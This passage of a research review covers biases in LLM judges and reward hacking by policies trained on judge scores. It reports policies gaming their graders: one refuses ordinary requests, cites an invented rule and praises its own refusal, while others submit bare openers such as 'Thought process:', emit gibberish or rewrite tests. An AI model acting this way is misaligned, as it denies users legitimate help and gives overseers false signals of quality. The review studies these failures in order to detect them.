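| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 9.6 |

These rates include some ordinary inconsistency, so they overstate the effect of bias. Over all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs but from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by about 22. However, the test may understate weaknesses that other judges share with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini to discard rewritten pairs in which the worse answer seemed to have become the better one, which would also discard pairs where the added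 feature had fooled Gemini.

### Position

Position bias is the easiest bias to isolate, because the tester can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. When Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and Claude-v1 23.8%. The two best judges in Norman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts on about 4% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench pairs. Most of the other judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, and the average rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Han and Kim's five judges changed their verdicts on 11% to 21% of the Arena conversations.

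When a judge changes its verdict after the answers are swapped, the cause may be random variation rather than position bias. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs but chose the two positions almost equally often, so most of its changes look like random variation. If a judge prefers one of the answers with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured 55.4% across judges from four families of open-weight models, and 78.8% for Gemma 2, so the order must have influenced those judges' verdicts. They were compressed versions of models from 2024, which may be why they did so much worse than the judges in the other two studies.

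The cause of position bias is still uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the way language models process text from left to right, but didn't test either idea. They did find that the names given to the assistants can matter as well as the order of the answers. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs when the standard prompt called them "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", but in only 11.2% after the researchers renamed the assistants.

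The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders, count a win only if the verdicts agree, and otherwise call a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls. Awuni and colleagues note that it also discards information, because a judge may have a real but weak preference that its position bias overrides. Randomising the order requires only one call per comparison. Over many comparisons the bias then affects both sides equally, but each single verdict is as biased as before, which is a problem if that verdict is used as a reward. Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects.

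### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a fair test for length bias adds length without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and had GPT-4 reword the list and insert the copy above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

More recent studies seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict for all 21 judges. They concluded that length bias had become a much smaller practical concern, at least with the one prompt they used. But in Zhou and colleagues' test, length reversed 11% to 41% of correct verdicts by general-purpose models released in 2025. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that in a preprint by Microsoft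 and Yonsei University researchers, changes in length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time.

The difference in method probably explains much of the conflict. Norman and colleagues looked at existing answers, which differ in many ways besides length. A judge could reward padding in some pairs and correctly reject a long, bad answer in others, leaving the correlation close to zero. The other two studies changed the answers and checked whether the verdict changed, which is a more direct test of bias. Their rates may still include some verdicts that flipped at random.

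Judges also differ in whether they prefer longer or more concise answers. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, compared five models on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five correctly preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they weren't judging by length alone.

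Zhou and colleagues suggest that the bias exists because models pick up stylistic preferences during pretraining. That fits with the bias persisting across so many judges, but it wouldn't by itself explain why Claude tends to show the opposite bias.

The direct remedy is to compare answers of similar length or to control for length statistically. AlpacaEval's correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. Any such correction has to fit the judge. In Soumik's results, Claude Sonnet 4 already leans towards short answers, so a fixed penalty for long ones would make its verdicts worse.

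### Self-preference

Judges often rate their own answers, or those of related models, more highly than people do. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but said they couldn't tell from this whether the models were biased. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated machine-written feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower.

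A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, since a strong model's answers may be better. On a maths problem with a known solution, a judge is biased if it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, but not if it prefers its own correct answer to a wrong one. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to other tasks by using trusted "gold" judgments as a proxy for each answer's true quality.

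Awuni and colleagues found a way to measure judges' bias toward their own model family without a gold standard for every answer. They took a larger and a smaller model from each of four families and had a judge from each family compare answers from all four. No judge saw its own answers, only those of the other model in its family. The obvious measure of bias, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, mostly reflected differences in answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked very biased (16 points) and the Yi judge not at all, but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

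The researchers kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by an average of 6.7 points. This bias didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, although the human labellers often disagreed with each other. The 6.7-point average was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0.

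Newer judges favour their own company's models less consistently. Han and Kim compared five judges' scores with human votes and found that three showed this preference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems about 10 points higher than voters did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored the same systems 25 points higher than voters, while Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, scored them 10 points lower. A shared maker therefore explains only some of these preferences. The comparison also assumes that the voters were right. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly preferred stories by models from their own family.

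Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce a judge's preference for its own output (self-preference) and could increase it.

There are several explanations, and more than one may be true. One is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token (a word or part of one) in text from a related model about twice the probability, on average, of a token in other text. Accounting for this removed 61% of the family effect in their statistical model, though they warn that this doesn't prove a cause. Another explanation is that a judge recognises its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But it came back when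 they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly, so style can't be the only clue.

The forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* includes a simpler possible explanation for self-preference. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself, and two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The judge then marks the wrong answer correct without favouritism. If this is a large part of the problem, hiding who wrote the answer won't help much.

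The usual remedy is a judge from a different family, or a panel with one judge from each family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. An outside judge isn't automatically neutral either. GPT-6 Luna, for example, favours Anthropic's models. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour models trained on data from a related model, a connection that can be hard to see. A developer who trains on one company's outputs and then uses that company's model as the judge may therefore get inflated scores.

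### Authority and style

Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite a source, whether or not the source supports them or even exists. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, attributed to an invented book on numbers. Such citations reversed between 3% and 13% of correct verdicts for the 2025 models in the table above, and 62.5% for Prometheus, an older model trained specifically as a judge. Invented details also misled the general-purpose models less often than the specialised judges. Zhou and colleagues think the general-purpose models' broader knowledge helps, and that specialised training may teach judges to rely on superficial signs of quality. The direct remedy is to have the judge check each citation, or to remove citations before judging if the task doesn't need them.

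Formatting is a bigger problem for the stronger judges. Zhou and colleagues found it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worst weakness, at 22.1%. Soumik found style biases between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favour of headings, bold type and lists over plain prose, while position bias in the same judges was at most 0.04. EconoTimes reports that the Microsoft and Yonsei researchers reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average by changing five features of presentation. For GPT-4o, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the verdict 39.4% of the time.

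People also like tidy formatting, and it sometimes makes an answer more useful. A developer who only cares about content can convert both answers to plain text before judging them. If presentation matters, the judge can score it separately, though Feuer and colleagues' results suggest that judges may barely distinguish presentation from content.

Reward models handled cited authority about as well as prompted judges but were more sensitive to statements of identity. When Zhou and colleagues added an opening such as "I am black" to the better answer, the reward models reversed between 18% and 55% of their correct verdicts, compared with 13% to 30% for the 2025 general-purpose models. These reversals may not be due only to prejudice, because an irrelevant personal remark arguably makes an answer worse. Testing an equally irrelevant remark, such as one about the writer's height, would help to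 separate the effect of prejudice from that of irrelevance.

Fixing several biases at once can improve a judge's overall accuracy, but the gains vary by model. Soumik tested nine debiasing strategies. The best improved agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemini Pro and GPT-4o showed smaller gains that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement of any configuration, 71.0% (κ = 0.55), at about a fifteenth of the cost of the best configuration with a larger model.

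## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from judges grading answers from models that were not trained on those judges' scores. When a judge's score becomes the reward, training makes the model's answers less and less like the ones used to measure the judge's accuracy.

### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues ran the standard experiment in 2022. Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human labels, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold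 scores during training.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the untrained policy. The distance d is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and untrained policies. α sets how much gold score the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart.

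The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start, or 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. A developer who watches only the proxy score can't detect either point. The formula can't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues also warned that it might break down for policies that can actively manipulate the proxy.

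The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

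More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gold score that M comparisons can support:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise the data limit by only 37%. If only 1% of answers were relevant, the data limit would start lower and still rise by only 84%.

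Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy, so their result is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning than Gao and colleagues' runs.

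Training against a prompted LLM judge produces the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they also graded the model's answers to a separate medical benchmark, using both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much. The Claude score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the GPT-4o-mini score kept rising to 72%. On science questions the decline was much steeper, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

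A fixed bias in Claude, the gold judge, can't explain the fall, because constant harshness would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that grew as the policy's style changed could explain it. They think exploitation is the better explanation because the policy's answers also became more uniform and template-like late in training.

### Similar accuracy, opposite results

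The gold score doesn't always fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2022 design to LLM judges, and some of its policies were still gaining gold score late in training. The researchers read the answers and found that one of these policies had learned to deceive the gold judge.

The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for scores close to the gold judge's.

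Each judge then supplied the only reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge never supplied the reward, but graded the policies' answers to 1,000 separate test prompts at intervals during training.

Before any policy training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 existing answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as κ does but also penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement. Most of the original Qwen3 models agreed with the gold judge clearly better when they reasoned, but after fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning were nearly equal. The last column of the table shows how the gold judge scored the policies trained with each judge.

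| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Poor (reward hacking) |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor (reward hacking) |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Poor (reward hacking) |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Poor (reward hacking) |

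Agreement on existing answers doesn't separate the judges that led to high gold scores from those that didn't. The best-scoring judge in the table, which also had rubrics written by the gold judge, still led to reward hacking. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point and produced opposite results. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also found that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted the exploits that policies later used.

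With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but no judge size prevented it, and neither did a penalty on KL divergence. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that larger judges delayed the collapse within one model family.

When policies were trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge, their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and vouch for its own refusal. The researchers inspected 100 of its answers and found this strategy in all of them. The gold judge's instructions already told it to look out for answers written to win high marks. Liu and colleagues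 rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the same 8B policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, the 70B Llama 3.1 model scored 36.4%, and o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 92.4%. The trick was less effective on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

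These numbers resemble the win rates of the constant answers that researchers designed to fool AlpacaEval's judge, but here the attack emerged from ordinary GRPO training on a judge's scores. Results varied with the starting model. The two Qwen policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well below Llama on Arena-Hard.

### When the second judge is fooled too

A common safeguard is to train with one judge and check the results with another. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this exposed the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, but the most deceptive policy passed the check.

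The reasoning judges' training may explain this. Policies did very well with gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, only when their training judges had imitated its long reasoning. An 8B judge trained on much shorter reasoning, about 43 tokens per answer compared with 982, led to worse hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. The training judge probably also inherits the gold judge's blind spots, in which case a weakness that a policy finds in the training judge also exists in the gold judge.

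The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. But GPT-4.1 is another OpenAI model, and Liu and colleagues didn't use Arena-Hard's other standard judge, Gemini 2.5, because its versions are less clearly labelled. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trick would work on a judge from another company.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives some evidence from maths problems, where an answer key determines which answers are correct. It trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K with rewards from a judge that didn't see the key. For the 4B model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The model had learned to write more convincing wrong answers, and the untrained judge's false-positive rate on them rose from 65% to 89%. For the 8B model, that rate rose from 44%, the lowest at the start,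 to 93%, the highest at the end.

The researchers then repeated the training with rewards based on the answer key. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge was no more lenient than before, which indicates that the earlier inflation came from optimising for the judge's approval. Judges from other model families had the same weakness. This suggests that the policy had not simply learned the peculiarities of one judge, which makes the problem harder to detect by switching to another.

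A panel of stronger judges catches many errors that a single weak judge misses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b to apply the rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked every criterion that the training judge had newly accepted since the last checkpoint.

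With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On the original policy's answers, this judge had wrongly accepted only about 10% of all criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the share of rejected new credits, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random will also produce wrong new credits, but random variation wouldn't explain the rise. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

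The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that were only implied, or mistook a related idea for the required one. This suggests that using a better judge makes such errors rarer but leaves the same kinds for a policy to exploit.

The panel also reversed its preference when it judged without rubrics. With rubrics, its members preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without them they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness, which explains the reversal.

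The rubrics encouraged this trade. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent, so a policy can earn most of the marks by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics and the trade as a correlation, and judges without a rubric are also biased, including about length. Still, we can't expect a second judge that uses the same flawed rubric to reveal the flaw.

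### Why an accurate judge can be a poor reward

A judge can also fail as a source of reward without being exploited. GRPO learns only from differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a judge that gives every answer the same score provides no training signal, even if that score is right.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with eight answers, of which six receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied. Under the GRPO formula, the six tied answers each get an advantage of +0.47, while the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but gets no information about which of the six is best.

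To see how much this matters, the researchers trained two small policies on medical and science questions with two different judges. The judge marked each criterion true or false in one version and gave a rating from 0 to 10 in another. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. But ratings from gpt-oss-20b, the stronger judge, were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four of its combinations, measured against three larger models. Policies trained on ratings still scored higher than those trained on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons.

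The gains were modest, with four of the seven below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final grader, gpt-oss-120b, was a larger model from the same family as the judge that had supplied the rewards. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because ratings close to the correct one received partial credit.

Frequent ties in a judge's rewards don't always make the trained policy worse. When gpt-oss-20b gave true-or-false verdicts on one policy's answers to medical questions without explaining itself first, 69% of pairs were tied, about twice as many as with explanations. In nearly 39% of groups, all eight answers had the same reward. Training on these verdicts still produced an equally good policy. But when a weaker 3B judge checked all of a rubric's criteria in one call, the share of science groups with identical rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for the same policy, and the policy's scores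 on both science tests fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues also found that this judge was more lenient when it checked all the criteria at once, so ties may not have caused the whole decline.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness for training to diverge. It proves that training is slow when the reward model gives the initial policy's answers very similar scores. Accuracy measures whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, not how far apart it scores them. A reward model may also separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, so no accuracy benchmark that ignores the policy can identify the best reward model for training it.

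GRPO partly compensates for small differences in marks by dividing by the standard deviation, but this doesn't help with exact ties. Finer marks break ties, but sometimes only through a trivial preference, like the extra tenth of a mark for a confident tone in the earlier example.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A trivial preference of this kind got into a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more often in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed until the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

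ChatGPT users could then choose among several personalities, including "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response there as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, this signal tended to score those with creature words higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

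OpenAI doesn't specify whether an LLM judge or a reward model produced the signal, or how large the preference was. If the training algorithm compared answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does, a small but consistent preference would have been enough to reinforce the habit. The preference would also have been hard to find by checking individual scores, because a single goblin metaphor is a reasonable example of playful writing and the problem was visible only in how often the models repeated it.

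The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred between the two settings. It hasn't published a comparison run without the reward, which would be stronger evidence. It did find a way the habit could spread further. Developers sometimes reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and the examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

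OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids any mention of goblins or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

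## Which of a judge's flaws does training find, and how fast?

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never exploits during training. Liu and colleagues' experiment showed that a judge's accuracy on existing answers doesn't reveal which flaws a policy will exploit. A better prediction must also account for the policy, because training can reinforce a trick only after the policy has tried it.

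### Judges that accept a colon

When correct answers come in too many forms for a program to recognise, developers often have an LLM judge compare each answer with a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, accepted these openers even though it was given the correct answer every time.

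The researchers tried ten such strings on a range of judges. On a set of general questions, a 70B Llama 3 model accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the Qwen judge, 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. The Llama model accepted a single colon 77% of the time. Larger models were not always harder to fool, since a 7B Qwen2.5 model accepted "Thought process:" only 12% of the time.

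*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that making a judge more accurate could make this problem worse. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5B DeepSeek model to check maths answers. It then accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were also more likely to be correct. But after about 450 training steps with this judge, the policy began to submit a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and its reward rose sharply. The original model had accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols in a direct test, but the policy trained with it never exploited this flaw. The researchers guessed that their policy was too weak to do so.

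### Errors a policy can repeat

A judge with a high false-positive rate can still provide a useful training signal if it accepts wrong answers at random, because no particular kind of wrong answer gets more reward than another. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and a random 60% of wrong ones. Correct answers still get 0.3 more reward on average, so the model still improves, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this result for GRPO and shows that learning reverses only if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

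Experiments mostly agree with the simple theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a case in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A 7B Qwen model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the simple theory does not fully explain.

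Errors that the policy can trigger are much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Lyu and colleagues, gives a way to predict which of these errors a policy will exploit first. It defines a pattern's exposure as how likely the policy is to produce the pattern, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate on it. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewards for that pattern in each step.

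Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it claims "the answer is correct" without any working, and the judge accepts 60% of these claims, so about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 of these answers are rewarded per step. In another 1% it writes only "Thought process:", and the judge accepts 90% of those, or about 2.3 per step. The judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate, but the policy should exploit the bare claim first because it is rewarded more often per step.

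To test this, the researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 known patterns, including "{", gibberish and fake system messages. They then planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data of a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy, with each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs, so that a pattern the judge often accepted was common in some runs and rare in others. The main experiment was 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps on maths problems. The researchers counted a policy as exploiting a pattern once the share of its answers that used the pattern and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

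In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, the researchers recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

Exposure has less of an advantage over the false-positive rate alone for predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time.

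The timing also fits. In the main runs, a pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, and doubling its exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation. In the invented example, the bare claim would reach 300 rewards after about 98 steps and "Thought process:" after about 130. In practice both would get there sooner, because every reward makes a pattern more common.

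Exposure may also explain the puzzle Huang and colleagues left. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both their judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. That was the only run in which the original judge's most exposed pattern earned enough early rewards. The policy could therefore exploit the original judge, but it usually earned too few rewards from a trick to learn it.

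Fixing one flaw delays exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy moved to another with a delay of 10 or 20 steps. Even without a fix, a different pattern sometimes took over later. Once nearly all the answers in a group are bare claims that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the group's average reward is about 0.6. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 90% of the time, beats that average and can spread if the policy still produces it occasionally. Exposure at the start of training therefore predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not which one it ends up using.

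### Why hard problems are riskier

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times.

The GRPO advantage explains much of this. As in the earlier example, an accepted answer gains most when it is the only one accepted in its group, and an exploit on a hard problem often is. With the slightly different standard deviation that Lyu and colleagues use, the only accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six accepted answers would get about 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so each accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

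How often the judge rejects an exploit also matters. A string that passes 60% of the time does far better than the average answer to a hard problem, so training reinforces it. On easy problems it does slightly worse than average, so training tends to suppress it. A score that includes this comparison with the average answer separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

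### Would a policy find these tricks unaided?

The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns. Before they did so, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one every 36 training steps. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The policy was also small, and a larger one might find tricks other than these 14.

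But similar contamination can happen by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to number puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed a test program, which is a common way to make fine-tuning data. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test. After fine-tuning on this data, two models that had not learned to cheat before did so during reinforcement learning, in 80–90% of attempts at the peak. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, even with the same data. The grader was a program, so the result is only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

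Policies can also find such tricks without planted examples, as happened in a run that Zhao and colleagues describe. Whether a policy finds one depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs on the same maths dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A trick can also become more common before it raises the reward, because the policy picks it up while learning the real task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps, and in the other two it never did. On both datasets, exploitation began earlier for features that had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones at the start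 of training. With only three such runs per dataset, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to measure exposure again during training.

Wrong answers that the judge accepts can also spread faster once they are common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, other things being equal, the pressure towards these answers grows with their share of all accepted answers.

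### Wrong answers that look right

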